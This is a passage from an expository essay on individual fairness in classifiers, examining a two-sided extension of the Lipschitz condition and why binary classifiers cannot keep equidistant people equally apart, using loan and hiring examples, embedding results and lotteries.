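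- If Dario's chance lies between the other two, those are at least 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48 apart, which is more than 0.4.
- If it lies above or below both, it is at least 0.24 + 0.32 = 0.56 from one of them, which is more than 0.3.

No rule satisfies the condition. With *c* at 0.5, one solution is 0.4 for Alma, 0.2 for Dario and 0 for Clara.

Even when a solution exists, finding the best one is harder than under the Lipschitz condition. The average of two rules that satisfy the Lipschitz condition always satisfies it too, but averaging can violate the two-sided condition. Suppose one rule gives Alma a 0.6 chance and Bruno 0.4, another gives Alma 0.4 and Bruno 0.6, and both satisfy the two-sided condition. If the lender chooses between the rules by tossing a coin, each applicant has a 0.5 chance before the toss, so the required difference disappears.

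The linear program depends on this property. The lower limit |*a* − *b*| ≥ 0.1 means that either *a* − *b* or *b* − *a* is at least 0.1, and a linear program can't express this either-or condition. For decisions with two outcomes, the lender could solve a separate linear program for each possible ranking of the applicants and keep the best result, but ten applicants have 3,628,800 possible rankings. Specialised methods can skip many of them, but they don't guarantee a quick answer for large populations. If someone first specifies who should have the better chance in each pair, a single linear program is enough.

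Later processing can also erase a difference that the condition requires. A tracking network might give two dissimilar visitors suitably different chances of being placed in each of two groups, but the card company could then show both groups the same card. Any later step that uses only the groups preserves the upper limit but can violate a lower limit, so somebody would have to inspect the company's final decisions to check the lower one.

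Dwork and Ilvento's remedy for competing advertisers, picking one at random, has the same problem. Suppose two visitors are 0.4 apart as candidates for a job, and the job advertiser, if picked, shows them its advertisement with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1. If three advertisers are equally likely to be picked, the visitors see the job advertisement with probabilities of about 0.17 and 0.03. The difference is about 0.13, but the two-sided condition requires at least 0.2.

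A submetric is no longer a safe substitute for the true metric either. The submetric that uses Bruno as its representative puts Alma and Clara at distance 0, so it allows the lender to give them the same chance. But their true distance is 0.4, so their chances should differ by at least 0.2. To be sure of satisfying both limits, the lender needs a low estimate of each distance for the upper limit and a high estimate for the lower one.

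The triangle inequality also gives a high estimate, because two people can't be further apart than the sum of their distances to the representative. For Alma and Clara, with Bruno as the representative, that sum is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. If the lender knows only that they are between 0 and 0.4 apart, it would have to keep their chances at most 0 apart and also at least 0.2 apart, which is impossible. It can meet both requirements only when the low estimate is at least *c* times the high one. Using Alma as a second representative solves the problem for this pair, because it gives their exact distance, but for a large population the arbiter would have to answer many more questions.

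The last drawback of a lower limit is that it can conflict with statistical parity. Between very different groups, parity leaves little except the constant classifiers that Dwork and colleagues called trivial, and a lower limit rules those out. For example, if Alma and Clara are each the only member of their group, parity requires them to have equal chances, but the two-sided condition requires their chances to differ by at least 0.2.

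The population of 1,000, in which 90% of the minority and 10% of the majority have lower credit scores, shows how large the enforced gap can be. Suppose people within a cluster are at distance 0 and the clusters are 1 apart. If low scorers see the good terms with probability *l* and high scorers with probability *h*, the difference between the groups' rates is

(0.1*l* + 0.9*h*) − (0.9*l* + 0.1*h*) = 0.8(*h* − *l*).

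The two-sided condition requires *h* and *l* to differ by at least 0.5, so the groups' rates must differ by at least 40 percentage points. Under the original condition, a lender could avoid this gap by showing everyone the same advertisement.

Dropping the requirement between groups, as Dwork and colleagues do for affirmative action, helps only partly, because the requirement can still fail within a group. In the earlier example of their matching scheme, the minority's high scorers are certain to see the good terms, and its low scorers have an 8/9 chance. The distance between these two sets of people is 1, but their chances differ by only 0.11.

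Other rules can combine parity with a lower limit on the difference in treatment inside each group. For example, the lender could give the majority's low and high scorers chances of 0 and 0.5 of seeing the good terms, and the minority's 0.4 and 0.9. Both groups would then see the good terms 45% of the time, but a high scorer from the majority would have a much smaller chance than one from the minority.

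### A metric that exaggerates the distance between groups

All these problems arise even when the metric is right. A wrong metric creates a more serious moral risk. In Fleisher's example of discriminatory admissions, a metric can count race as a difference between applicants. Suppose such a metric puts a black and a white applicant with the same record 0.3 apart. The Lipschitz condition allows a university to give the white applicant a 0.7 chance of admission and the black applicant 0.4, but it also allows the university to give both 0.6. The two-sided condition requires the university to discriminate, because the applicants' chances must differ by at least 0.15.

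A university can satisfy the extension by favouring either applicant. But one that selects for likely success in a racist job market has a reason to favour the white applicant, and one that wants to treat both equally can no longer do so.

Such a metric can arise without ill will. Eva considers one that gives weight to whatever predicts the outcome. If a group has a higher rate of default or reoffending, membership in the group is predictive, and so are many features correlated with it. The metric will then tend to place members far from non-members.

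A supporter of the extension can reply that people who trust a metric enough to justify differences in treatment with it should also trust it enough to require them. If the distance of 0.3 is wrong, the original condition already allows a hostile university to discriminate, and the remedy is to correct the metric.

This is a good reply for decision-makers who use all the freedom they have, as the lender did with Alma, Bruno and Clara. But the extension changes the outcome for those who would otherwise have been fairer than the metric. If a hostile university and a well-meaning one use the same biased metric, only the hostile one discriminates under the original condition, whereas under the extension both must treat the two applicants differently.

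The supporter can add that the original condition also forces mistakes. Räz notes that a metric which puts everyone at distance 0 allows only constant classifiers. More generally, a metric that understates a distance may prevent a university from responding to a real difference in need or ability. Neither version is therefore harmless when the metric is wrong. However, the extension adds a new kind of forced mistake, which is discrimination when the metric's error corresponds to a difference in race.

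Someone can also reasonably trust a submetric for the upper limit but not for the lower limit, whereas the reply treats trust in a metric as all or nothing. Ilvento's submetrics are designed for the upper limit, but a lower limit that reliably separates people also needs a metric that never understates a distance.

A submetric that never overstates a distance offers some protection against forced discrimination, because a lower limit based on it never requires more difference in treatment than one based on the true metric would. Ilvento's rule is to use the smallest distance when arbiters disagree slightly. If the rule also covered large disagreements, a single arbiter who saw no relevant difference between the two applicants could remove the requirement to treat them differently. But using the smallest distance can't correct a bias that all the arbiters share.

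The precaution also works only for the two-sided condition and exact distances. The equal-ratio and same-order forms depend on how distances compare with each other, so understating one distance changes what they require. The submetric based on Bruno places Alma closer to Clara than to Bruno, so the same-order form would force the lender to treat Alma more like Clara than like Bruno.

Another precaution is to apply the lower limit only to pairs within the same group. Dwork and colleagues' doubts about distances between groups are more serious for a limit that requires different treatment. With this restriction, no metric could directly require a university to treat a black and a white applicant with the same record differently. But the restriction would also exclude cases like that of Thlimmenos, because comparing him only with other Jehovah's Witnesses would not have helped him.

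## Three equally different people: why no binary classifier keeps them equally apart

Better judgements could in principle correct a biased metric, but Ilvento's doubt about the extension would remain even if the metric were perfect. She writes that no binary classifier "will maintain relative distances between three equally distant individuals". She does not prove this in her paper, but a proof takes only a few lines.

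A binary classifier gives each person a single chance *p*, so three people become three points on a line from 0 to 1. Write their chances in increasing order as *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃. Under total variation distance, the gap between the lowest and the highest is

*p*₃ − *p*₁ = (*p*₃ − *p*₂) + (*p*₂ − *p*₁).

The largest gap is therefore always the sum of the other two. If all three gaps equal *t*, then *t* = 2*t*, so *t* must be 0. A binary classifier can make the three gaps equal only by giving all three people the same chance.

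A binary classifier can always keep two people as far apart as the metric allows, provided no distance exceeds 1. Dwork and Ilvento proved that it can do this for any chosen pair while satisfying the Lipschitz condition for the whole population. Their construction sets the pair's chances of a positive outcome first, then adds everyone else one at a time. Each new person starts with a provisional chance, and the construction adjusts it just enough to bring it within the permitted distance of the chances already set. By the triangle inequality, moving it closer to one person's chance never takes it too far from another's. A third person's chance can therefore always stay within the maximum differences, but it may have to be very close to someone else's.

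### Three loan applicants

Farid, Greta and Hugo apply for a loan, and each has one weakness. Farid has a short credit history, Greta's income varies from month to month, and Hugo already has large debts. Their files are otherwise equally good. Suppose the metric adds 0.2 to the distance between two applicants for each of these three respects in which they differ. Farid and Greta differ in credit history and income, so they are 0.4 apart. The other two pairs also differ in two respects, so their distances are the same.

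The lender has many ways to satisfy the Lipschitz condition:

| Chances (Farid, Greta, Hugo) | Farid and Greta | Greta and Hugo | Farid and Hugo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, Greta's chance is halfway between the other two, though nothing in the files suggests that she is a mix of Farid and Hugo. The lender could put Farid or Hugo in the middle instead, but one of the three has to be there unless two of them have the same chance.

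A deterministic lender has even fewer options. It can only approve or reject each loan, so at least two of the three people must get the same decision. If it lends only to Farid, his treatment is at distance 1 from Greta's and Hugo's, while theirs are at distance 0 from each other. The distance of 1 also exceeds the upper limit of 0.4.

The last row of the table is an exception to Ilvento's sentence as she wrote it, because a constant classifier keeps the three distances equal, at zero. The result holds only if different people must also be treated differently. Ilvento was discussing that requirement, so she probably assumed it.

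Two of the four exact forms, exact distances and equal ratios, require keeping these three applicants equally apart, so no binary classifier can satisfy either. The same-order form allows only constant classifiers here. The two-sided condition doesn't require equal gaps, and the rule in the first row of the table satisfies it with *c* = 0.5, the largest value any rule can achieve here.

The lender may have no good reason to avoid the last row. If the three weaknesses are equally serious, Farid, Greta and Hugo are equally likely to repay, and most people would think it fair to give them equal chances of a loan. The lender would find it hard to justify to Hugo lowering his chance just because his file differs from Greta's. The metric measures how different the three are, but the lender can only respond by giving some of them a higher chance than others. The impossibility is therefore partly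 a reason to doubt that fairness requires equal gaps.

### The same result with log-ratio distance

The log-ratio distance, which Dwork and colleagues offered as an alternative, gives the same result for probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, so the problem is not specific to total variation.

Take three different chances *p* < *q* < *r*. For each pair, the log-ratio distance is the logarithm of the larger of two ratios, one for the loan and one for the refusal:

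| Pair | Ratio for the loan | Ratio for the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest and middle | *q*/*p* | (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*) |
| Middle and highest | *r*/*q* | (1 − *q*)/(1 − *r*) |
| Lowest and highest | *r*/*p* | (1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*) |

In each column, the last ratio is the product of the two above it. All three ratios are greater than 1, so the last is the largest. The lowest and highest chances are therefore always further apart than either other pair. If two of the chances are the same, the distance between them is 0, so the three distances can be equal only if all three chances are the same.

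With log-ratio distance, unlike total variation, the largest distance can be less than twice the smallest. Chances of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 have log-ratio distances of 1.61, 1.61 and 2.20. Chances of 0.001, 0.5 and 0.999 have distances of 6.21, 6.21 and 6.91, which are closer to equal. But the Lipschitz condition allows such extreme chances only for people whom the metric places that far apart. If the metric places three people about 0.4 apart, the lender could use chances of roughly 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Their log-ratio distances are 0.22, 0.22 and 0.41, so the advantage over total variation is small.

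Probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 are a special case because each is infinitely far from every other probability. Chances of 0, 0.5 and 1 are therefore formally equally far apart, since all three distances are infinite. The Lipschitz condition forbids this for people who are a finite distance apart.

### Distances that are almost equal

Exact ties are rare under a fine-grained metric, so the three-person result might seem to depend on a coincidence. To test this, suppose a different metric puts Farid and Hugo 1.00 apart, Greta and Hugo 0.99 apart, and Farid and Greta 0.98 apart.

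A binary classifier can keep these distances in order. If Farid has a chance of 0, Greta 0.4 and Hugo 1, the gaps are 1 between Farid and Hugo, 0.6 between Greta and Hugo, and 0.4 between Farid and Greta, all within the upper limits. The same method works for any three people whose distances are all different. The two who are furthest apart get the lowest and highest chances, and the third gets a chance closer to that of the person they more closely resemble.

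The gaps do not keep the proportions of the distances. The largest distance is only 2% greater than the smallest, but the largest gap is 2.5 times the smallest. Moving Greta to 0.5 would reduce this factor to 2, but the gaps would no longer keep the order of the distances. No placement could reduce the factor further, because the largest of three gaps is the sum of the other two. To keep the ratios, Farid and Hugo would have to be 0.98 + 0.99 = 1.97 apart. They are much closer than that, so the failure of the equal-ratio form hardly depends on the distances being exactly equal.

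The order is also sensitive to small changes in distance. If Farid were 0.98 from Hugo and 1.00 from Greta, a change of only 0.02 in each distance, Hugo would have to take the middle place, and his chance might drop from 1 to 0.4. We can hardly expect a human arbiter to judge such small differences. If the arbiter calls such comparisons too close to judge, as Ilvento's relaxed method allows, and the lender treats them as ties, Farid, Greta and Hugo are equidistant again, and only a constant classifier keeps the order.

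When the two longest distances are tied, the same-order form can force the lender to treat two different people identically, even though it is intended to protect differences. Suppose Farid is 0.4 from both Greta and Hugo, who are 0.3 from each other. The same-order form requires Farid's chance to be equally far from both of theirs. If their chances are on opposite sides of his, they are further from each other than from him, which reverses the arbiter's judgement. The lender must therefore give Greta and Hugo the same chance, despite the difference of 0.3 between them.

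### A generalist and three specialists

With a fourth person, even the order can be impossible to keep when there are no ties at all. Suppose a company is hiring an analyst for work that involves statistics, programming and writing. One candidate is competent at all three. Each of the others excels at one and is weak at the rest. The arbiter puts the generalist closer to each specialist than any two specialists are to each other:

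| Pair | Distance |
|---|---|
| Generalist and statistician | 0.31 |
| Generalist and programmer | 0.32 |
| Generalist and writer | 0.33 |
| Statistician and programmer | 0.51 |
| Statistician and writer | 0.52 |
| Programmer and writer | 0.53 |

The company gives each candidate a chance of an interview. Each specialist's chance is above or below the generalist's, and a specialist with exactly the generalist's chance can count as either. With three specialists, at least two must be on the same side. Of those two, the chance of the one nearer the generalist lies between the generalist's and the further specialist's, or equals one of them. The further specialist's chance is therefore at least as close to the nearer specialist's as to the generalist's, although the arbiter judged the further specialist to be closer to the generalist.

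For example, the company might give the generalist a 0.5 chance, the statistician 0.35, the programmer 0.6 and the writer 0.8. Every gap is within the upper limit. But the writer's chance is closer to the programmer's (0.2 away) than to the generalist's (0.3 away), although the writer is much more like the generalist than like the programmer. Giving the writer a lower chance than the generalist creates the same problem with the statistician.

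This case is stronger than that of three equidistant people in two ways. The longest distance to the generalist and the shortest distance between specialists differ by 0.18, so slightly different judgements would not remove the problem. A constant classifier also fails, because the arbiter sees differences in distance and the same-order form requires the gaps to differ too.

A looser rule could let unequal distances become equal, as long as their order was never reversed. The company could then give the generalist and the statistician a chance of 0.5 each, the programmer 0.25 and the writer 0.75, without reversing any of the arbiter's comparisons. But the statistician and the generalist would then have identical chances, even though they are 0.31 apart.

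The conflict arises even if the arbiter doesn't compare distances. Suppose the arbiter says only whether two candidates are similar, and judges the generalist similar to each specialist but no two specialists similar to each other. The company wants similar candidates to have chances within some fixed gap of each other, and dissimilar candidates to have chances further apart than that. But whatever gap it chooses, if two specialists' chances are both higher or both lower than the generalist's, and both within the gap of the generalist's, they are also within the gap of each other.

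Graph theorists, who study networks of points and links, call this pattern a claw. One point is linked to three others, none of which are linked to each other. Graph theorists represent similarity on a line by giving each point an interval and linking two points if their intervals overlap. When all the intervals have the same length, two points are linked only if their midpoints are close enough, just as two candidates count as similar if their chances are close enough. Fred Roberts proved that if intervals of varying lengths can represent a network, then intervals of equal length can represent it exactly when it contains no claw. *A Short Proof that "Proper = Unit"* gives a shorter proof.

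*Metric-Fair Prompting* makes a yes-or-no demand of this kind, that dissimilar pairs get different predictions. Its method labels each possible answer to a medical question correct or incorrect. If "different predictions" means different labels, the demand can conflict with getting the answers right, because a question with four options and one right answer has three that should all be labeled incorrect, however dissimilar they are. If it means different probabilities, the classifier can give every option its own, but it can't keep all of a claw's similar pairs within a fixed gap and all its dissimilar pairs further apart than that.

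More specialists make the mismatch worse. The generalist is each specialist's nearest neighbour, the most similar other candidate. *Maximizing the Maximum Degree in Ordered Nearest Neighbor Graphs* (2024) cites a known result that, however many points there are, the number sharing one nearest neighbour cannot exceed the kissing number of the space. This is the largest number of equal-sized balls that can touch another of the same size without overlapping, which is 2 on a line, 6 in a plane and 12 in three-dimensional space. If ten specialists all resemble the generalist more than they resemble one another, a binary classifier can preserve this for at most two of them.

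### When people lie on a line

Ilvento's tax example also has three people, but not this obstacle. The distance from poor to rich (1) is the sum of the other two distances (0.5 each), and the largest gap in treatment must likewise equal the sum of the other two gaps. Rates of 0, 0.5 and 1 therefore keep all three distances exactly. The tax is unfair because the government chose bad rates when better ones were available, whereas no choice of chances would have kept Farid, Greta and Hugo each 0.4 from the other two.

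The same holds for Alma, Bruno and Clara, whom the lender compared by credit score alone. If a metric is the difference between two people's scores on a single scale, and no distance exceeds 1, a binary classifier can reproduce every distance for any number of people. It does this by using the scores as chances, shifted if necessary to lie between 0 and 1.

Checking people three at a time is not enough to show that they all lie on a line. Suppose a lender looks only at whether applicants have a steady job and whether they have a long credit history, and each difference adds 0.3 to the distance. Four applicants represent the four possible combinations:

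- Ida has both.
- Jonas has only the job.
- Karim has neither.
- Lena has only the credit history.

Ida and Karim are 0.6 apart, and Jonas is 0.3 from each, so those three fit on a line with Jonas in the middle. Every other group of three also fits on a line, but all four people together do not. Lena is also 0.3 from both Ida and Karim, so a classifier that keeps these distances must put both Jonas and Lena at the midpoint and give them the same chance, although they are 0.6 apart. A binary classifier therefore can't always keep the distances between people, even when they differ in only two yes-or-no facts.

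The number of separate dimensions in which people differ therefore matters more than how many people there are or how much they differ. Ilvento expects similarity metrics to be simpler than the files behind them. Someone judging college applicants can't hold every grade and essay in mind, she argues, and probably relies on a simple idea of a good student, such as one with talent and a good work ethic. That makes the metric easier to learn, but going from two qualities to one would still make a great difference to a binary classifier. If three applicants score (0.3, 0.3), (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.65) for talent and work ethic, on scales from 0 to 1, and the metric is straight-line distance, then each pair is about 0.4 apart. No binary classifier can keep these applicants equally apart without treating all three alike.

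Representing the answers to triplet queries can require many dimensions. *Dimension-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Contrastive Embeddings for Triplets, Terminals & Top-k Nearest Neighbors* (2023) defines the triplet dimension of a set of points as the smallest number of dimensions a map needs to get every such comparison right. For *n* points, *n* − 1 dimensions are always enough, but some sets need at least *n*/2. An arbiter's answers about 100 applicants could therefore require 50 dimensions, and a binary classifier has only one. Even a map that preserves only each point's *k* nearest neighbours can need a number of dimensions that grows in proportion to *k*.

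Ilvento's submetrics avoid the conflict when they use a single representative, because they place everyone on a line according to their distance from that representative alone. With Farid as the representative, Greta and Hugo are both at 0.4, so the submetric sets the distance between them to 0. A binary classifier that gives Farid a chance of 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each matches these distances exactly. Adding Greta as a second representative corrects the distance between her and Hugo to 0.4. All three distances are then correct, but a binary classifier can no longer match them.

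A lender with only two outcomes therefore has to decide which differences to keep. Dwork and Ilvento suggest that if one axis of the metric matters most, the classifier should put the people at the extremes of that axis as far apart as the metric allows. If the lender cares most about the difference between a short credit history and an unsteady income, it can give Farid a 0.6 chance and Greta 0.2, which keeps their full distance of 0.4. Hugo's chance must then be from 0.2 to 0.6, so it will be within 0.2 of Farid's or Greta's, even though his debts make him as different from each of them as they are from each other.

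## How much difference can be kept: more people, more outcomes, lotteries

Under the Lipschitz condition, if a lender has only two outcomes, its treatment of at least two of Farid, Greta and Hugo differs by at most 0.2, half their distance under the metric. With more applicants, the smallest gap shrinks further. Adding outcomes can restore the gap, and a lottery can restore it in a different sense. The calculations below are the author's own, except where a source is credited.

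### More people on the same line

Suppose *n* applicants are all at distance *d* from one another. The Lipschitz condition keeps the highest and lowest chances within *d*. In increasing order, the *n* chances have *n* − 1 gaps between neighbours, and these gaps add up to at most *d*. The smallest gap therefore can't be larger than

*d*/(*n* − 1).

Even spacing reaches this limit, so no rule can do better.

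| Applicants | Largest possible value of the smallest gap | If *d* is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | *d*/2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | *d*/4 | 0.1 |
| 11 | *d*/10 | 0.04 |
| 101 | *d*/100 | 0.004 |

For these applicants, the two-sided condition is possible only if *c* is at most 1/(*n* − 1). No fixed fraction works for every population.

Mathematicians have studied the same problem for distances in general. Matoušek and Sidiropoulos (2008), in *Inapproximability for metric embeddings into R^d*, define the distortion of a map as the smallest factor *D* such that, after rescaling, the map shrinks no distance and stretches none by more than *D*. If no two people are more than 1 apart, the largest *c* a lender can achieve is 1 divided by the smallest distortion of any map from its applicants to a line. For *n* equidistant people, the smallest distortion is *n* − 1.

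For a mixed population, the smallest possible distortion is hard to compute. Matoušek and Sidiropoulos cite a proof by Bădoiu and others that finding it on a line is NP-hard, even to within a factor of roughly *n*^(1/12), so unless P equals NP, no efficient method can do it for every population. Checking whether a binary classifier can keep all the distances exactly is easier. They also cite a lemma of Menger's that a population fits on a line if every group of four does. The example of Ida, Jonas, Karim and Lena shows that checking groups of three is not enough.

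A lender might care more about the typical pair than the worst one. *On average distortion of embedding metrics into the line* takes this approach for maps that never increase a distance, as the Lipschitz condition requires. With eleven equidistant applicants, the lender could give six of them a chance of 0.4 and the other five no chance. Then 30 of the 55 pairs keep their full distance, and the average gap is 55% of *d*. Spacing the chances evenly keeps only 40% on average. But the first rule gives both people in each of the other 25 pairs the same chance, so the differences within those pairs are lost completely despite the higher average.

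### What a further outcome adds

With *k* outcomes, a classifier can keep *k* people exactly equidistant at any distance *d* up to 1. It gives each person their own outcome with weight *d* and a common distribution *Q* with weight 1 − *d*:

*Mx*ᵢ = (1 − *d*)*Q* + *d*·*E*ᵢ,

where *E*ᵢ means outcome *i* for certain. The common part cancels when we compare two people. One has *d* more of the first outcome and the other has *d* more of the second, and half the sum of these differences is *d*.

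Suppose the lender offers three kinds of loan. One has a guarantor, which suits Farid's short credit history. Another has instalments that follow the borrower's income, which suits Greta, and the third refinances old debts, which suits Hugo. If *Q* gives each loan a probability of 1/3 and *d* is 0.4, the chances are:

| | Guarantor | Flexible instalments | Refinancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farid | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
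| Greta | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Hugo | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

With three outcomes, the total variation distance equals the largest of the three differences in probability, so every pair is 0.4 apart, and no one has to be placed between two others.

The lender can choose any *Q*, and some choices are much worse for the applicants. Suppose the outcomes are a refusal, a loan with flexible instalments and a refinancing loan, and *Q* gives a refusal with certainty. Farid then has no chance of a loan, and Greta and Hugo each have a 0.4 chance of the loan that suits them, but any two of the three are still 0.4 apart.

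With only three outcomes, four people can't all be kept equally far from one another. *The geometry of Minkowski spaces* (2007), a survey, proves that a plane holds at most three equidistant points under the general type of distance that includes total variation. The exception is the rectilinear plane, where distances are measured along a street grid and four points fit. Sets of three probabilities that add up to 1 lie in a plane, but the exception doesn't apply to them, because the points at a fixed total variation distance from a centre form a hexagon, while on a street grid they form a square.

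A third outcome still helps larger groups. Suppose each pair among seven people is 0.4 apart. The lender can give one person a probability of 1/3 for each outcome. For each of the other six, it can start from those same probabilities and move 0.2 from one outcome to another, which it can do in six ways. The treatments of any two people are then between 0.2 and 0.4 apart. With two outcomes, the smallest gap would be at most 0.067.

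From four outcomes on, there can be more equidistant people than outcomes. Koolen, Laurent and Schrijver, in *Equilateral Dimension of the Rectilinear Space*, studied equidistant points whose coordinates have the same sum. Shifting and rescaling turn such points into probability distributions. They found that the maximum is *k* points for up to three coordinates, five for four coordinates, and at least *k* + 1 for every larger number. An example that Lemmens and Parsons (2015) give in *On the number of pairwise touching simplices* becomes the following set of chances after division by 4:

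| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Person 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Person 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Person 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Every pair is 0.5 apart, and mixing the same distribution into each person's can produce any smaller distance. Lemmens and Parsons also list seven such points for five coordinates and nine for six. At distance 1, however, no two people can share a possible outcome, so *k* outcomes are enough for only *k* people.

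The bonus is also limited at smaller distances. Alon and Pudlák (2002) proved in *Equilateral sets in l_p^n* that at most a constant times *k* log *k* points can be equidistant in *k* dimensions. A lender would need a very long list of outcomes to keep a thousand applicants exactly equidistant.

For other populations, a third outcome may hardly help. Matoušek and Sidiropoulos cite a result that some sets of *n* points need distortion proportional to *n* in the plane, the same growth rate as on a line. In three dimensions, which correspond to four outcomes, the minimum distortion they cite for the worst sets grows with the square root of *n*.

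### Better and worse versions of one good

Separate outcomes solve the three-person problem only if they differ in kind. Suppose the columns of the first table of chances are a standard-rate loan, a higher-rate loan and a refusal. The total variation distances are still 0.4, but every applicant would prefer Farid's chances to Greta's and Greta's to Hugo's. If a standard-rate loan is worth 1, a higher-rate loan 0.5 and a refusal 0, the expected values are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Greta is in the middle again, and the gap between Farid and Hugo is twice the gap between Greta and either of them.

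The same happens with any other values, because a single number per person always puts people on a line. If the Lipschitz condition also applies to the gaps in value, so does the limit of *d*/(*n* − 1). If the three outcomes are not all worth the same, the lender also cannot keep the three distributions equally far apart while giving them the same expected value. Distributions with the same expected value then lie on a line, and no three different points on a line are equidistant.

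Tax rates, risk scores and prison sentences are single numbers, but total variation ignores how far apart those numbers are. If three robbers are certain to get 2, 3 and 10 years, every pair is at distance 1, even though the first two sentences are much closer to each other than to the third. Ignoring how much better one outcome is than another is acceptable for three kinds of loan but not for three lengths of sentence.

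### Measuring everyone against one person

A lender with only two outcomes could choose one applicant as a reference and set each person's chance to their distance from that applicant, which always satisfies the Lipschitz condition. With Farid as the reference, his chance is 0 and Greta and Hugo each have 0.4, so the distance between them is lost, as it is with the submetric based on Farid. With eleven equidistant people, the rule keeps 10 of the 55 distances.

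To avoid favouring anyone, the lender might pick the reference at random each morning. Each of the three then has an overall chance of

(0 + 0.4 + 0.4)/3 ≈ 0.27.

Every morning's rule separates two of the three pairs, but averaging the rules produces a constant classifier.

If the distances are unequal, averaging gives each person a chance equal to their average distance from the whole group, themselves included. Alma, Bruno and Clara get chances of 0.2, 0.13 and 0.2. Alma and Clara are the furthest apart but get the same chance, and Bruno gets a lower one only because he is the most typical.

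### One loan for three people

The lender could also hold a lottery in which exactly one of Farid, Greta and Hugo gets a loan. Each has a 1/3 chance of winning, so the total variation distance between any two people's chances is 0. Yet any two of them get different results if either of the two wins, which happens with probability 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3.

No other procedure with two outcomes can give every pair different results more often. If nobody wins or everybody wins, no pair gets different results. If one or two people win, two of the three pairs do. At most two thirds of the pairs therefore differ in any draw, so the three probabilities can't all be above 2/3. For eleven people, the same count gives a maximum of 30/55, or about 0.55, and the maximum approaches one half as the group grows.

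How the lender runs the draw also matters. Dwork and Ilvento warn that choosing people one after another can be unfair even if each decision is fair in isolation. Suppose the lender considers the three applicants in order, accepts each one it considers with probability 0.5, and stops after the first success. Their overall chances are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. People with connections to the company may hear of the opportunity first and benefit from the order. Shuffling the applicants beforehand gives each a chance of about 0.29.

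Wu and colleagues measure treatment by people's results when they derandomise a classifier, turning it from randomised to deterministic. They draw all the randomness in advance, which fixes each person's result, and then limit the probability that two people's results differ. With the single cutoff that the lender picked each morning, this probability equals the gap between the two people's chances of approval. An earlier method by Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan in effect gives each person an independent cutoff. Wu and colleagues proved that this method can give almost identical people different results about half the time, as if the lender had tossed a coin for each of them.

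Their own method is a compromise:

1. A random grouping separates any two people with a probability equal to the distance between them.
2. Each group receives its own random cutoff.
3. A person gets the positive outcome if their original chance reaches their group's cutoff.

If the original classifier satisfied the Lipschitz condition, the probability that two people get different results is at most 1.5 times the distance between them, plus a small error. The method works only for metrics that allow such a grouping. In an example with 500 possible cutoffs, Wu and colleagues guarantee with a probability of at least 3/4 that at least 76% of pairs within a distance of 0.05 get identical results.

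For Farid, Greta and Hugo, all with a chance of 1/3, the procedures compare as follows:

| Procedure | Probability that two people's results differ | Number of loans |
|---|---|---|
| One cutoff for everyone | 0 | 0 or 3 |
| Cutoffs by random group | 0.18 | 0 to 3 |
| A separate cutoff for each person | 0.44 | 0 to 3 |
| Exactly one winner | 0.67 | 1 |

The applicants' chances are the same in every row, so total variation can't distinguish between the procedures. The table also shows why a shared cutoff is awkward for a lender with a fixed budget. When the lender makes one loan on average, the three pairs' probabilities of getting different results add up to 2 minus the variance of the number of loans. If it must make exactly one loan, the variance is zero and the sum is 2, the largest possible value.

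### Equal chances and different results

If we measure difference in treatment by how often two people's results differ, a binary classifier can keep each pair among Farid, Greta and Hugo exactly 0.4 apart. Each morning the lender picks at most one of their three weaknesses, each with probability 0.2, and refuses only the applicant who has it. On the 40% of mornings when it picks none, it approves everyone. Farid and Greta get different results only when the lender picks his weakness or hers, which happens 40% of the time. The same is true of the other two pairs.

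This works even for the generalist and the three specialists, although no set of chances could keep their order. The company singles out the generalist with a probability of 0.06, the statistician with 0.25, the programmer with 0.26 and the writer with 0.27. It gives that person the opposite result from the other three. If it singles out no one, all four get the same result. The generalist and the statistician then get different results with a probability of 0.06 + 0.25 = 0.31, and the programmer and the writer with 0.26 + 0.27 = 0.53. These probabilities match the arbiter's distances, as do those for the other four pairs.

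This doesn't refute Ilvento's remark, which is about classifiers where a person's treatment is the probability they are assigned. But it raises the question of whether people with equal chances have been treated differently in the sense the objection to the Lipschitz condition requires.

In the lottery with one winner, the differences between Farid, Greta and Hugo play no part in what happens to them, because any two of three applicants with identical files would also get different results two thirds of the time. A limit on how often two people's results may differ would forbid the lottery for three identical people, since 2/3 is more than their distance of 0. This is a serious drawback when there is only one loan to give, because a draw with equal chances seems the fairest way to choose among equals.

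The rule that picks a weakness each morning is easier to defend. It treats people with the same weakness alike, and when it refuses only Hugo, it does so because of his debts.

However, someone who deserves a better chance than another person won't be satisfied just because their results differ. Suppose the university with 100 places for 100 strong and 100 weak applicants tosses one coin, and admits all the strong ones on heads and all the weak ones on tails. A strong and a weak applicant then always get different results, which is the greatest difference possible. But each still has a 0.5 chance of admission, so the strong applicant has the same complaint as in the ordinary lottery.

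## Order of merit: saying who should be treated better

When the strong applicant loses her place on a coin toss, her complaint is that she deserved a better chance than the weaker applicant, not that they were treated too similarly. Distances can't express this complaint because they have no direction. An order of merit expresses it by ranking people on a quality that matters for the task, which determines who should fare at least as well as whom.

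### Treatment that rises with worthiness

Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022), in *What Is Fairness?*, build a definition of fairness on such a ranking. Following Aristotle, they give each person a worthiness *w*, a number that reflects whatever should count for the decision, and a treatment *t*. They then define three kinds of fair treatment:

- Treatment can be proportional to worthiness, so that *t* = *k* × *w*, with the same *k* for everyone.
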